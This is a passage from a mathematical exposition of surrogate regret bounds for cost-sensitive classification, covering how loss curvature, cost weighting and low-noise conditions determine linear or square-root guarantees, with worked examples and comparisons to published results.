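One remedy is to restrict how widely the costs can vary at each input. Let h(x) be the expected value of Z at x, such as a person's expected donation. Scott assumes that there are constants C₀ and β > 1 such that, at every input,

P(|Z − h(x)| ≥ t | X = x) ≤ C₀t^(−β) for all t > 0.

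If the variance of Z is at most σ² everywhere, Chebyshev's inequality gives this condition with β = 2 and C₀ = σ².

Suppose that ψ₀(v) is at least a constant times v^s. For the squared, exponential and logistic losses, s = 2. Scott proved that the calibration function is then at least a constant times

ε^(s + (β−1)(s−1))

for small ε, and that it grows at least linearly for larger ε. With s = 2 and β = 2, the exponent is 3, so for small values the excess cost is at most proportional to the cube root of the excess surrogate risk. Under a stricter condition, in which the probability of a deviation of size t falls like e^(−ct²) for some c > 0, Scott recovers the exponent s. This condition holds whenever all values of Z lie in a fixed interval. Scott also proves faster rates for populations with few inputs near the decision boundary.

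The exponent for power-law tails has a strange property. It rises with β, so lighter tails give a weaker guarantee. The reason lies in one step of the proof, which bounds an expected cost by integrating C₀(w + |h(x) − g|)^(−β) over w, where g is the cost of a mailing. When h(x) is close to g, this expression can be far above 1 for small w, but it stands for a probability. Replacing it by 1 wherever it exceeds 1 gives

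E[ |Z − h(x)| | X = x ] ≤ C₀^(1/β)·β/(β−1).

If A denotes the right-hand side, the triangle inequality gives W(x) ≤ |h(x) − g| + A. The total is now at most a constant plus the cost of a wrong decision, and the rest of Scott's argument gives the exponent s for every β > 1.

The average deviation is never more than the standard deviation σ, so with bounded variance and the squared loss, a wrong decision that costs ε has a surrogate excess of at least ε²/(ε + σ). This function is convex, so it also bounds the population averages. If σ = 5 and the excess surrogate risk is 0.01, the excess cost is at most 0.23, whereas Scott's original inequalities give a bound of 0.80.

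The conditions in both versions limit only the spread of donations around their expected value, so neither requires an upper limit on W. A person with an expected donation of $10,000 has a very large W, but failing to write to them is correspondingly costly.

### Assuming an upper limit on the total

To address this, Wang assumes that W(x) ≤ M for every input. This limits only the expected costs, so individual costs can be much larger than M. Wang then takes the lowest surrogate excess over all pairs (m₁, m₋₁) that differ by ε and add up to at most M, and forms the biconjugate of the resulting function of ε.

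For margin losses with convex ψ₀, we can find the result without a new minimisation. We showed earlier that W·ψ₀(ε/W) never increases when the weight does, so the lowest value is at W = M. The calibration function is therefore

M·ψ₀(ε/M),

which is convex, so it is its own biconjugate.

| Loss | Equal-cost function ψ₀(v) | Calibration function when W ≤ M | Limit for very large M |
|---|---|---|---|
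| Hinge | v | ε | ε |
| Smoothed ramp (a bounded, smooth relative of the hinge) | v | ε | ε |
| Squared | v² | ε²/M | 0 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1−v²) | M − √(M²−ε²) | 0 |
| Logistic | ½[(1+v) ln(1+v) + (1−v) ln(1−v)] | ½[(M+ε) ln(1+ε/M) + (M−ε) ln(1−ε/M)] | 0 |
| Distance-weighted discrimination, parameter 1 | v + 1 − √(1−v²) | ε + M − √(M²−ε²) | ε |

The last row differs from Wang's table, which gives v for the equal-cost function and for the capped one. This loss equals 1/v for margins v of at least 1 and 2 − v for smaller ones. At η > 1/2, the best score is √(η/(1−η)), and the conditional risk there is

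2√(η(1−η)) + 2(1−η).

Substituting η = (1+v)/2 turns this into √(1−v²) + 1 − v. The risk at a score of zero is 2, so the exact difference is v + 1 − √(1−v²). At v = 1 the difference is 2, twice the printed value. Wang's entry is a valid lower bound, and it is the exact limit when W has no cap, but using it can make the bound on the excess cost up to twice as large as necessary. For a general parameter, we divide both formulas by it. Wang's rows for the other seven losses are correct.

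For the logistic and exponential losses, ψ₀(v) ≥ v²/2, so the calibration function is at least ε²/(2M). Inverting it gives

R(f) − R∗ ≤ √(2M × excess surrogate risk),

a bound that Wang (2026), in *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules*, states for both losses. If M = 100 and the excess surrogate risk is 0.01, the excess cost is at most √2 ≈ 1.41.

### Using the average total instead of the maximum

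The bound with M treats every input as if it had the highest total. We can avoid this by applying Jensen's inequality under a different distribution of inputs.

As before, D(x) is the excess cost at x and D_L(x) is the conditional surrogate excess. We already know that D_L(x) ≥ W(x)·ψ₀(D(x)/W(x)). Now reweight the population so that each input counts in proportion to W(x), and write E_Q for averages under this new distribution. For any function G of the input,

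E[W(X)·G(X)] = E[W]·E_Q[G(X)],

where E[W] is short for E[W(X)]. Therefore

R_L(f) − R_L∗ = E[D_L(X)]
≥ E[W(X)·ψ₀(D(X)/W(X))]
= E[W]·E_Q[ψ₀(D(X)/W(X))]
≥ E[W]·ψ₀(E_Q[D(X)/W(X)])
= E[W]·ψ₀((R(f) − R∗)/E[W]).

The fourth line is Jensen's inequality. In the last line W cancels, because E_Q[D(X)/W(X)] = E[D(X)]/E[W]. Inverting ψ₀ gives

R(f) − R∗ ≤ E[W]·ψ₀⁻¹((R_L(f) − R_L∗)/E[W]).

The only condition on the costs W is that their mean, E[W], is positive and finite. This condition is mild because every example is misclassified either by a given classifier or by the one that always makes the opposite decision. Their risks therefore add up to E[W], so if E[W] were infinite, at least one of them would have infinite risk.

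Suppose that one input in 99 has W = 100 and the others have W = 1. Then M = 100, but E[W] = 2. For an excess logistic risk of 0.01, the new bound is 2 × ψ₀⁻¹(0.005) ≈ 0.20, while the bound based on M is about 1.41.

An average excess cost of 0.20 is attainable. Suppose every decision is wrong and has an excess cost of W/10, which is 10 at the rare inputs and 0.1 at the others. The average excess cost is then (10 + 98 × 0.1)/99 = 0.2. If all the scores are zero, the surrogate excess at each input is W·ψ₀(0.1) ≈ 0.005W, which averages 0.01.

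The bound with E[W] is never worse than the bound with M, since E[W] ≤ M and W·ψ₀(ε/W) never increases with W. It also agrees with the earlier counterexample, where E[W] = K and the squared-loss bound is √(K × 1/K) = 1, exactly the excess cost.

For fixed costs, the new bound can be tighter than the earlier one from ν. In the running example, W(x) = 0.1 + 0.8η(x), so E[W] = 0.1 + 0.8π, where π is now the share of positives in the population. With the weighted squared loss and an excess surrogate risk of 0.01, the earlier bound limited the excess cost to 0.047. If 2% of cases are positive, E[W] = 0.116 and the new limit is √(0.116 × 0.01) ≈ 0.034. In the three-group population, where π = 0.175, the new limit is 0.049, slightly looser than the earlier one. Both bounds are valid, so we can use the smaller one.

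E[W] is also easier to estimate than M. It equals E[C], so we can estimate it by averaging the weights in the data, whereas a sample may not contain the inputs with the highest totals. However, the estimate may be unreliable if a few very large weights dominate the average.

### Published versions of the reweighting step

The idea of moving the costs into the distribution long predates these bounds. *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels* (2008) calls it a folk theorem that a classifier's expected cost equals the mean weight times its error rate under the reweighted distribution. Zadrozny, Langford and Abe used this in 2003 for a method called costing, which keeps each training example with probability proportional to its weight, trains an ordinary classifier on the examples kept, and averages the classifiers from several such draws. If the largest weight is 100 and the mean is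 2, each draw keeps about 2% of the examples.

*Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (2021) extends the identity to surrogate losses. For any margin loss, the weighted surrogate risk equals the mean weight E[W] times the unweighted surrogate risk under the reweighted distribution. Reweighting changes both how often each input occurs and the probability of each label given the input. Applying the equal-cost theorem of Bartlett and colleagues to the reweighted distribution gives the bound with E[W]. The paper states the result for linear calibration functions, but the same identity also gives the bound for nonlinear ones.

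The bound with E[W] also follows from a more general inequality, the first theorem in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024). The theorem allows two positive factors that vary with the input, one multiplying the surrogate excess and the other dividing the target excess. Setting them to 1/W(x) and W(x), respectively, gives the bound. The theorem requires 1/W(x) to be bounded above, which excludes populations where W comes arbitrarily close to zero. We don't need that condition for this choice, because the final step depends only on the product of the two factors, which is always 1.

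### Lowering the total by subtracting a baseline

In treatment choice, much of W comes from what patients would experience under either treatment. Residual weighted learning removes part of this by predicting each patient's outcome without using the treatment, only their characteristics, and subtracting the prediction from the actual outcome. The new weight is the absolute value of the remainder, divided by π. If the remainder is negative, the label switches to the treatment the patient did not receive.

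If outcomes have no random variation, a baseline of 5.5 leaves remainders of 0.5 and −0.5 for the patients with expected outcomes of 6 and 5. Both kinds of patient now have treatment 1 as their label, so m₁ = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and m₋₁ = 0. A wrong decision still costs 1, but W has fallen from 11 to 1. For the squared loss, the smallest surrogate excess for that mistake rises from 0.09 to 1. Random variation reduces this gain. If outcomes differ from the baseline by 2 on average under each treatment, W is 4 and the smallest surrogate excess is 0.25.

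*Augmented Outcome-weighted Learning for Optimal Treatment Regimes* (2017) gives square-root bounds for weights adjusted by a baseline, with a constant M_g in place of M. Its bound for the exponential loss is √(2M_g × excess surrogate risk), the same form as Wang's. Its bound for the logistic loss replaces the 2 with 8, so it is twice as large as the one that follows from ψ₀(v) ≥ v²/2.

For the hinge loss, the baseline does not affect the calibration function. *Dimension-reduced outcome-weighted learning for estimating individualized treatment regimes in observational studies* (2026) finds that, with adjusted weights, the risk at a score of zero still exceeds the lowest risk by the difference between the two expected costs, whatever their total.

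A lower W does not by itself mean that the trained rule is better, because changing the weights also changes the surrogate risk. The caution about comparing different losses therefore applies here too.

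## Finding the exponent: when a power law holds

To halve the bound on the excess cost, we have to halve the excess risk for the weighted hinge loss, but cut it to about a quarter for the weighted squared loss. The difference lies in how steeply ψ rises from zero. If ψ(ε) ≥ kε^s for some constants k > 0 and s, then

R(f) − R∗ ≤ (excess surrogate risk / k)^(1/s).

Dividing the excess surrogate risk by 100 divides this bound by 100 when s = 1, by 10 when s = 2, and by about 4.6 when s = 3. If the inequality holds for one value of s, it also holds for every larger value with a different k, so we look for the smallest s. Multiplying the loss by a constant changes k but not s.

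The exponent can't be below 1. Since ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, its graph lies on or below a straight line from the origin, while ε^s with s < 1 rises more steeply than any line near zero. Cao, Bao and colleagues therefore call a linear bound the best possible for a loss chosen independently of the data distribution (*Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, 2025).

### Zhang's condition

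For equal costs, Zhang gave a condition that yields such a bound directly. There must be constants c > 0 and s ≥ 1 such that, for every η,

|η − 1/2|^s ≤ c^s·H(η).

Zhang wrote the right-hand side with the surrogate excess at a score of zero, which equals H(η) for convex calibrated losses.

As before, let v = |2η − 1| be the increase in the conditional error rate from a wrong decision. Then |η − 1/2| = v/2, and the condition becomes

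H(η) ≥ (v/(2c))^s.

The right-hand side is convex in v because s ≥ 1. It therefore lies below the biconjugate as well, and the population bound gives

(excess error rate / (2c))^s ≤ excess surrogate risk.

Taking the root gives Zhang's theorem, which states that the excess error rate is at most 2c times the excess surrogate risk raised to the power 1/s. The constants for the four standard losses come from the equal-cost functions ψ₀. In the table, u is the excess surrogate risk.

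| Loss | Bound on ψ₀(v) | s | c | Excess error rate at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | = v | 1 | 1/2 | u |
| Squared | = v² | 2 | 1/2 | √u |
| Exponential | ≥ v²/2 | 2 | 1/√2 | √(2u) |
| Logistic | ≥ v²/2 | 2 | 1/√2 | √(2u) |

Weighting the loss by the costs leaves the exponent alone. If ψ₀(v) ≥ kv^s, the closed form for weighted losses gives

ν(ε) = w·ψ₀(ε/w) ≥ kε^s / w^(s−1).

The weight w never exceeds B, the larger of α and 1−α, so ν(ε) ≥ (k/B^(s−1))·ε^s. For the weighted squared loss with α = 0.1, this lower bound is ε²/0.9. It has the right exponent but a pessimistic constant. When the excess surrogate risk is 0.01, it limits the excess cost to 0.095, about twice the exact limit of 0.047.

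### Reading the exponent from the loss near zero

We can often find s without computing ψ₀. Since v now has another meaning, write the margin loss as φ(t). At η = (1+v)/2, its conditional risk is

((1+v)/2)·φ(t) + ((1−v)/2)·φ(−t).

Suppose that φ is convex and twice continuously differentiable, with φ′(0) < 0 and φ″(0) > 0. For small t, φ(t) ≈ φ(0) + φ′(0)t + ½φ″(0)t². Substituting this and the corresponding expression for φ(−t), we get

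conditional risk ≈ φ(0) + vφ′(0)t + ½φ″(0)t².

The linear terms nearly cancel, because the two labels are almost equally likely and pull the score in opposite directions. The quadratic terms add up. The minimum is at t = −vφ′(0)/φ″(0), a small positive score, and subtracting its risk from φ(0), the risk at score zero, gives

ψ₀(v) ≈ v²φ′(0)² / (2φ″(0)).

So the exponent is 2, and two derivatives at zero determine the constant. We can check it against the exact functions.

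| Loss | φ′(0) | φ″(0) | Approximation | Value at v = 0.1 | Exact ψ₀(0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | −2 | 2 | v² | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Exponential | −1 | 1 | v²/2 | 0.005 | 0.005013 |
| Logistic | −1/2 | 1/4 | v²/2 | 0.005 | 0.005008 |

Rescaling the score does not change the constant, because replacing φ(t) by φ(2t) multiplies both φ′(0)² and φ″(0) by 4. But reducing the curvature φ″(0) while keeping the slope φ′(0) fixed increases the constant, and the formula no longer applies when φ″(0) = 0.

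### Exponents other than 1 and 2

Suppose that near zero the loss departs from a straight line like a power of |t|:

φ(t) ≈ φ(0) − bt + a|t|^p, with a, b > 0 and p > 1.

The term a|t|^p is the same for both labels, so the conditional risk is approximately φ(0) − bvt + a|t|^p. Setting the derivative to zero for t > 0 gives apt^(p−1) = bv, so the best score t∗ is (bv/(ap))^(1/(p−1)). At that score, at^p = bvt/p, and therefore

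ψ₀(v) ≈ bvt∗ − bvt∗/p = (1 − 1/p)·bv·t∗.

Since t∗ is proportional to v^(1/(p−1)), the whole expression is proportional to v^(1 + 1/(p−1)), and

s = p/(p−1).

For p = 2 this is the previous result. The formula is exact for the family of losses φ(t) = 1 − t + |t|^p/p. Each loss is convex and positive, with φ′(0) = −1, so it is calibrated for equal costs. Its best score is v^(1/(p−1)), and ψ₀(v) = v^s/s.

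| p | s | ψ₀(v) | Largest excess error rate at surrogate excess 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 3 | v³/3 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 2 | v²/2 | 0.141 |
| 3 | 3/2 | (2/3)v^(3/2) | 0.061 |
| 4 | 4/3 | (3/4)v^(4/3) | 0.039 |

The loss with p = 4, the polynomial 1 − t + t⁴/4, is strictly convex and infinitely differentiable, yet its bound is better than a square root. The loss with p = 3/2 has a continuous first derivative but infinite curvature at zero, and its bound is only a cube root.

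The best score explains the pattern. As v increases, the lowest risk falls at a rate that depends only on the losses at the best score, because a small shift of the score away from its optimum has no first-order effect. Differentiating the conditional risk with respect to v gives

ψ₀′(v) = ½[φ(−t∗) − φ(t∗)],

which is close to −φ′(0)·t∗ when t∗ is small. If the best score moves away from zero in proportion to v, ψ₀ grows like v². If it moves away faster, ψ₀ grows faster, and if it jumps straight to a positive value, ψ₀ has a positive slope at zero and the bound is linear. The hinge loss does this: its best score jumps from −1 to 1 at η = 1/2.

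### When a convex loss has a linear bound

For a convex margin loss φ that is differentiable at zero with φ′(0) < 0, the bound is linear exactly when φ is affine on some interval around zero.

One direction has a one-line proof. If φ has slope −b from −r to r, a score of r has conditional risk φ(0) − brv, so ψ₀(v) ≥ brv.

Conversely, suppose φ is not straight on any interval around zero. Then, by convexity, the average of φ(t) and φ(−t) is strictly larger than φ(0) for any t > 0. This average is the conditional risk at t when v = 0, so the risk at t stays above φ(0) for small enough v. Because the risk is convex in the score, the best score lies between 0 and t. Since t was arbitrary, the best score tends to zero as v does. The slope of ψ₀ also tends to zero, which rules out a linear lower bound.

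This criterion doesn't require a corner anywhere. Take the hinge loss and round its corner at t = 1 with a parabola that runs from 1−δ to 1+δ, for δ between 0 and 1:

φ(t) = 1 − t for t ≤ 1−δ,
φ(t) = (1+δ−t)²/(4δ) for t between 1−δ and 1+δ,
φ(t) = 0 for larger t.

The pieces meet with equal values and equal slopes, so the derivative is continuous, and it never changes faster than 1/(2δ) per unit of score. For η above 1/2, the best score is 1 + δ − 2δ(1−η)/η. Inserting it gives

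ψ₀(v) = (1−δ)v + 2δv²/(1+v).

The first term is linear, and it disappears only when the rounding reaches zero.

| δ | Fastest change of slope | Excess error rate at surrogate excess 0.01 | At surrogate excess 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hinge) | infinite | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.019 | 0.0002 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.053 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.073 | 0.0071 |

The losses in the last two rows look almost the same on a graph, but their guarantees differ by a factor that grows as the surrogate excess shrinks. With δ = 1, the loss is straight for negative margins and curved for positive ones, and curvature on one side is enough to produce a square root in the guarantee.

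In the running example, with α = 0.1 and cost weights, the loss with δ = 0.5 has ν(ε) ≥ ε/2. An excess surrogate risk of 0.01 therefore guarantees an excess cost of at most 0.02, and using the exact ν lowers this bound to 0.017. Averaging the hinge over small shifts of its corner, with an infinitely smooth density that vanishes for shifts of 1/2 or more, gives a loss with derivatives of every order. This loss still equals the hinge around zero, so its bound is also linear.

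Convexity is essential to the criterion. The sigmoid-shaped loss 1 − tanh(t) is smooth and not straight on any interval, but ψ₀(v) = v.

### The square-root theorem and its assumptions

The common summary that smooth losses give square-root bounds is therefore too broad. The theorem behind it has narrower assumptions. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, consider convex margin losses that are twice continuously differentiable. In the notation used here, they assume φ′(0) < 0 and φ″(0) > 0. They also assume that the model class is complete, meaning that at each input its members can produce every real score, as the class of all measurable functions can. They prove that there are positive constants c, C and T such that

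cv² ≤ ψ₀(v) ≤ Cv² for 0 < v ≤ T.

The lower inequality guarantees a bound at least as good as a square root near zero, and the upper one shows that no better power is possible. Zhong repeats the result for smooth margin losses.

The proof makes the second-order expansion rigorous. The best score t∗ is zero at v = 0, and the implicit function theorem shows that it is differentiable in v, with derivative −φ′(0)/φ″(0) at v = 0. Taylor's theorem expresses ψ₀(v) as the integral of t times the second derivative of the conditional risk, from 0 to t∗. Near zero, that second derivative lies between two positive constants, so the integral lies between two multiples of t∗², and hence of v².

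The summary depends on the assumption that φ″(0) > 0. The polynomial 1 − t + t⁴/4 and the infinitely smooth version of the rounded hinge meet all the other conditions but have φ″(0) = 0, and their exponents are 4/3 and 1, respectively. The usual smooth losses satisfy the assumption, so the summary holds for logistic regression and boosting.

### Polyhedral losses and strongly convex losses

Two earlier theorems, from Frongillo and Waggoner's *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* (2021), cover a wider range of targets: any finite number of labels and decisions, with any costs. A loss is polyhedral if, for each label, it is the maximum of finitely many linear functions (with constant terms). The hinge loss is an example. Frongillo and Waggoner prove that every consistent polyhedral loss has a linear bound.

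With two labels, their argument is short. The conditional risk of a polyhedral loss is lowest at one of finitely many corner scores, and the best corner changes finitely many times as η moves from 0 to 1. Between two changes, the excess cost and the excess surrogate risk of any fixed score are both linear in η. The ratio of excess cost to excess surrogate risk is therefore largest at one end of the interval, so checking finitely many values of η is enough.

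For the uneven hinge loss with γ = 4 and α = 0.2, these values of η are 0, 0.2 and 1. At η = 0, a wrong decision has an excess cost-sensitive risk of 0.2 and an excess surrogate risk of at least 0.05, a ratio of 4. At η = 1, the excess cost-sensitive risk and the smallest excess surrogate risk are both 0.8, so the ratio is 1. At η = 0.2, no decision is wrong. The constant is therefore 4, which matches the steepest slope of the bound derived earlier for this loss.

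Frongillo and Waggoner also give a general formula for the constant as a product of three factors: the largest possible difference in target loss, a measure of how slowly the surrogate risk grows away from its minimisers, and the reciprocal of the smallest distance between a best score and a score that leads to a wrong decision. For the ordinary hinge loss with equal costs, these are 1, 2 and 1, so the formula gives 2, although the exact constant is 1. The factor of 2 comes from η = 1/2, where the risk grows most slowly but no decision is wrong.

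Their second theorem is a partial converse. It shows that the bound can't be better than a constant times a square root if the surrogate is consistent, its gradient is locally Lipschitz (near each point, the gradient changes at no more than a fixed rate), and the expected loss is strongly convex (its curvature is at least some positive amount) near a boundary score. A boundary score is one that is optimal when two decisions tie, such as zero at η = α.

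The proof keeps the score at the decision boundary and varies the probability η. In the running example with the weighted squared loss, a score of zero at η = 0.1 + λ gives a negative prediction, so the excess cost-sensitive risk is λ. The excess surrogate risk is λ²/(0.18 + 0.8λ), which is about 0.038 for λ = 0.1 and 0.0005 for λ = 0.01. When λ falls by a factor of 10, the excess surrogate risk falls by a factor of 72. Varying the score at a fixed η would not work, because every calibrated loss has a linear bound at any single η. The exponent describes what happens as η approaches the threshold, so populations with few inputs near the threshold can have better exponents.

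For margin losses, Mao and colleagues make stronger assumptions than Frongillo and Waggoner to prove that nothing better than a square root is possible, although they describe their assumptions as weaker. A twice continuously differentiable loss has a locally Lipschitz gradient, and φ″(0) > 0 makes the expected loss strongly convex near zero, so their assumptions imply Frongillo and Waggoner's. The rounded hinge with δ = 1 meets Frongillo and Waggoner's assumptions but not theirs, because it has no second derivative at zero. Mao and colleagues add a guarantee that the bound is no worse than a square root, along with results for restricted model classes.

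Frongillo and Waggoner's example is a Huber loss, which equals (1−t)² for margins between −1 and 1 and is linear on either side of that interval. It resembles the rounded hinge, but its curved part contains zero, so its bound grows as the square root of the excess surrogate risk.

The two theorems do not divide all losses into linear and square-root ones, because some losses satisfy neither theorem's conditions. The rounded hinge with δ strictly between 0 and 1 is not polyhedral, and its risk at η = 1/2 is flat around zero and therefore not strongly convex there. The quartic loss also falls outside both theorems.

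As noted earlier, no strictly proper loss can improve on the square-root rate in a general bound on the error of the probability estimates. Mao and colleagues credit Bao (2023) with earlier lower bounds of this kind for several families, including the losses associated with Shannon entropy. These results concern the distance between estimated and true probabilities, so they don't rule out a linear bound on the cost of a decision. For example, the Brier score is still strictly proper after we add the misclassification cost itself, with the cut-off at p = α. Under this combined loss, a wrong decision that costs ε has a surrogate excess of (p−η)² + ε, so the excess cost never exceeds the excess surrogate risk.

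That sum is awkward to train on because it jumps at p = α. Cao and colleagues combine an entropy with the lowest achievable target risk in a similar way, but obtain a loss that is convex and smooth in the score, with a linear bound for any finite set of decisions. For two decisions, the rounded hinge is already a smooth loss with a linear bound, which refutes what they describe as a widespread belief that the two properties conflict.

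### How unequal costs bend the curve

For the weighted squared loss,

ν(ε) = ε² / (2α(1−α) + |1−2α|ε).

When ε is small, the first term in the denominator dominates and ν(ε) ≈ ε²/(2α(1−α)). When ε is large, the second dominates and ν is nearly a straight line with slope 1/|1−2α|. The two terms are equal at

ε = 2α(1−α)/|1−2α|,

which is 0.18/0.8 = 0.225 for α = 0.1. With equal costs there is no such crossover, and the function is exactly 2ε².

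The slope of the curve on logarithmic axes is its local exponent. For this loss, the slope is 1 + 2α(1−α)/w, where w is the denominator above. With α = 0.1, it falls from 2 at ε = 0 to 1.5 at the crossover and 1.2 at ε = 0.9, the largest possible excess cost.

The crossover moves towards zero as α falls, to 0.020 for α = 0.01 and 0.002 for α = 0.001, but for α below 1/2 it is always more than twice α. A classifier that predicts positive for everyone has an excess cost of at most α, since it makes only false alarms. The curve is therefore nearly linear only at excess costs larger than this trivial classifier can have, so very unequal costs do not make the squared loss almost as good as the hinge.

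For example, when α = 0.001, an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 guarantees an excess cost of at most 0.0117. This is close to a linear bound but nearly twelve times the worst excess of the trivial classifier. At an excess surrogate risk of 0.0001, the bound is 0.0005, which is informative because it is below the trivial classifier's worst excess, and the curve is already bending towards its square-root form. For excess costs up to α, the local exponent never falls below 5/3. When α is above 1/2, the same argument applies to predicting negative for everyone.

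### Near zero and over the whole range

A local expansion gives a power law near zero, but a guarantee has to hold at the model's excess surrogate risk, where the expansion's constant may be too large. For example, the rounded hinge with δ = 1 has ψ₀(v) = 2v²/(1+v), which is close to 2v² for small v but equals 1 at v = 1, where 2v² is 2. At an excess surrogate risk of 0.01, using 2v² would bound the excess error rate by 0.071, although 0.073 is possible. The weaker inequality ψ₀(v) ≥ v² holds on the whole range and gives a valid bound of 0.1.

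The exponent itself carries over whenever the excess cost has an upper limit. Suppose that ψ(ε) ≥ kε^s holds only up to some ε₀, and let B be the largest possible excess cost. Because ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, the ratio ψ(ε)/ε never decreases, so beyond ε₀

ψ(ε) ≥ kε₀^(s−1)·ε.

And since ε ≤ B, we have ε ≥ ε^s/B^(s−1). Combining the two,

ψ(ε) ≥ k(ε₀/B)^(s−1)·ε^s

on the whole range. Only the constant gets worse, by a factor of (ε₀/B)^(s−1).

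When costs vary from example to example, B may not exist. A convex function can then follow a power law with exponent s > 1 near zero but grow linearly further out, so that no single power law with that exponent holds over both ranges. This is why Scott's power-law guarantee for such costs applies only when the excess surrogate risk is below a certain constant.

### A calibrated loss with no power law

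Calibration guarantees that ψ is positive away from zero, but not that it follows a power law. The exponent s = p/(p−1) grows without limit as p approaches 1, which suggests building a counterexample from a loss that is differentiable at zero but departs from its tangent there faster than |t|^p for every p > 1.

Let φ(t) = 1 − t + g(|t|), where g(0) = 0 and

g′(t) = 1/ln(1/t) for t between 0 and 1/e, and g′(t) = 1 for larger t.

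The slope of g rises continuously from 0 to 1, so the slope of φ rises from −2 to 0 and φ is convex. The function φ is positive everywhere, and φ′(0) = −1, so it passes the derivative test for equal costs.

The conditional risk is 1 − vt + g(|t|). Its minimum is where g′(t) = v, so the best score is t = e^(−1/v). For this family the slope of ψ₀ at v is exactly the best score, and therefore

ψ₀(v) = ∫₀^v e^(−1/x) dx ≤ v·e^(−1/v).

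As v tends to zero, e^(−1/v) becomes smaller than any power of v, so no inequality ψ₀(v) ≥ kv^s with k > 0 can hold. The value of ψ₀ is 0.019 at v = 0.5, 0.0002 at v = 0.2 and 0.0000004 at v = 0.1.

Minimising this loss still leads to the right decisions in the limit, but the guarantee improves very slowly. A surrogate excess of 0.01 bounds the excess error rate by 0.42, and reducing the surrogate excess a hundredfold lowers the bound only to 0.18. Weighting the loss by unequal costs doesn't help, since the factor w·ψ₀(ε/w) vanishes just as fast.

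### Why a linear bound does not settle the choice of loss

Under a linear bound, excess target risk shrinks at least as fast as excess surrogate risk, but the bound doesn't determine how fast the surrogate risk shrinks. Frongillo and Waggoner compare typical rates for a sample of n examples. Excess surrogate risk often falls like 1/√n for a polyhedral loss and can fall like 1/n for a smooth loss. Applying the linear bound to the first rate and the square-root bound to the second gives 1/√n for the target in both cases. They note that an earlier argument that the hinge is better than the logistic and exponential losses implicitly assumed equal surrogate rates.

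Mahdavi (2014), in *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization*, reached a similar conclusion from a smoothed hinge loss. Smoothness helps with optimisation and with generalising from a sample, but it can weaken the bound on excess error rate in terms of excess surrogate risk. The rounded hinge avoids this weakening but may not keep every advantage of smooth losses. One route to fast rates, used by Bartlett and colleagues, requires a uniformly convex loss, and the rounded hinge is not uniformly convex because part of it is linear.

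Optimisation and approximation also affect the choice. Mao and colleagues consider smooth losses easier to optimise than polyhedral ones, particularly with deep neural networks. Their bound for smooth losses also contains the minimizability gap, which is the best risk within the model class minus the average of the best conditional risks the class can reach at each input. The general bound for polyhedral losses instead contains the approximation error, which is at least as large. Smooth losses don't have this second advantage over the hinge loss, for which their table lists a linear bound with the minimizability gap.

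Every convex margin loss with a linear bound, such as the hinge loss, has a best score that jumps at the threshold. A model with continuous scores can only approximate this jump, and how much surrogate risk this adds depends on how many inputs lie near it. By contrast, the best score for the logistic loss varies continuously with the input if η does, wherever η is strictly between 0 and 1. In 2004, Zhang saw no practical evidence that logistic regression classified better than methods such as support vector machines, despite their different losses.

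## Improving the exponent when few cases are close calls

If the excess Brier score is 0.0001, the excess cost is at most the square root of that score, 0.01. A model comes near this limit only if it is wrong on almost every input and each mistake costs about 0.01, which requires nearly the whole population to have η within about 0.01 of the threshold α.

Let r be the excess cost, u the excess surrogate risk and p the probability that the decision at a random input is wrong. The average wrong decision costs r/p. The Brier score has ψ(ε) = ε², so Jensen's inequality, applied to the wrong decisions alone, gives u ≥ p·(r/p)², or

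r ≤ √(pu).

If p = 1, the limit on excess cost-sensitive risk is 0.01. If the model is wrong on only 4% of inputs (p = 0.04), the limit falls to 0.002. When there are fewer mistakes, each must add more risk on average to reach the same total, and mistakes that add more risk require disproportionately more excess surrogate risk. When close calls are rare, there are few inputs on which a mistake would add only a little risk.

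### Two forms of the low-noise condition

Mammen and Tsybakov introduced a condition in 1999 that makes "rare" precise. They studied equal costs, but we can state it for any α. In its first form, there are constants A > 0 and b > 0 such that, for every t > 0,

P(0 < |η(X) − α| ≤ t) ≤ A·t^b.

A larger b means fewer close calls. Inputs with η exactly equal to α don't count, because neither decision is wrong there.

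The second form limits how often a classifier can be wrong, given its excess cost. There are constants c > 0 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for every classifier,

p ≤ c·r^ρ.

The number ρ is the noise exponent. With ρ = 0 and c = 1, the condition holds for every population and so adds nothing. (Many papers call this exponent α, which here is the cost parameter.)

The first form implies the second, with ρ = b/(1+b). Tsybakov (2004), in *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning*, gives a short proof for equal costs that carries over to any α. At most At^b of the inputs are close calls, so the model is wrong on at least p − At^b of the inputs that lie further than t from the threshold. Each of those mistakes costs more than t, hence

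r ≥ t·(p − At^b).

This holds for every t, and the right-hand side is largest when At^b = p/(1+b). Inserting that t gives

r ≥ [b/(1+b)]·p·[p/(A(1+b))]^(1/b),

which is a constant times p^((1+b)/b). Solving for p gives p ≤ c·r^(b/(1+b)). For b = 1, the constant is c = 2√A.

Bartlett and colleagues also prove the converse. Suppose the close calls, those with 0 < |η − α| ≤ t, have probability p, and a classifier is wrong on exactly these cases. Its excess cost is at most tp, so the second form gives p ≤ c(tp)^ρ. For ρ < 1, solving for p gives the first form.

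The extreme case, ρ = 1, is Massart's condition, under which no input lies within some distance h of the threshold except exact ties. Every wrong decision then has an excess cost of at least h, so p ≤ r/h.

Tsybakov relates the exponent to the shape of η near the decision boundary. Suppose the input is a single number x with a bounded density and the boundary is at x = 0. If η crosses the threshold linearly, then b = 1 and ρ = 1/2, which Tsybakov considers a typical case. A jump at the boundary corresponds to ρ = 1, and a plateau to ρ near 0. Bartlett and colleagues used a family of this kind in simulations, with log-odds proportional to |x|^q on either side of the boundary. The noise exponent is ρ = 1/(q+1), so when q = 3, which makes the crossing flat, ρ = 1/4.

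### Deriving the better exponent

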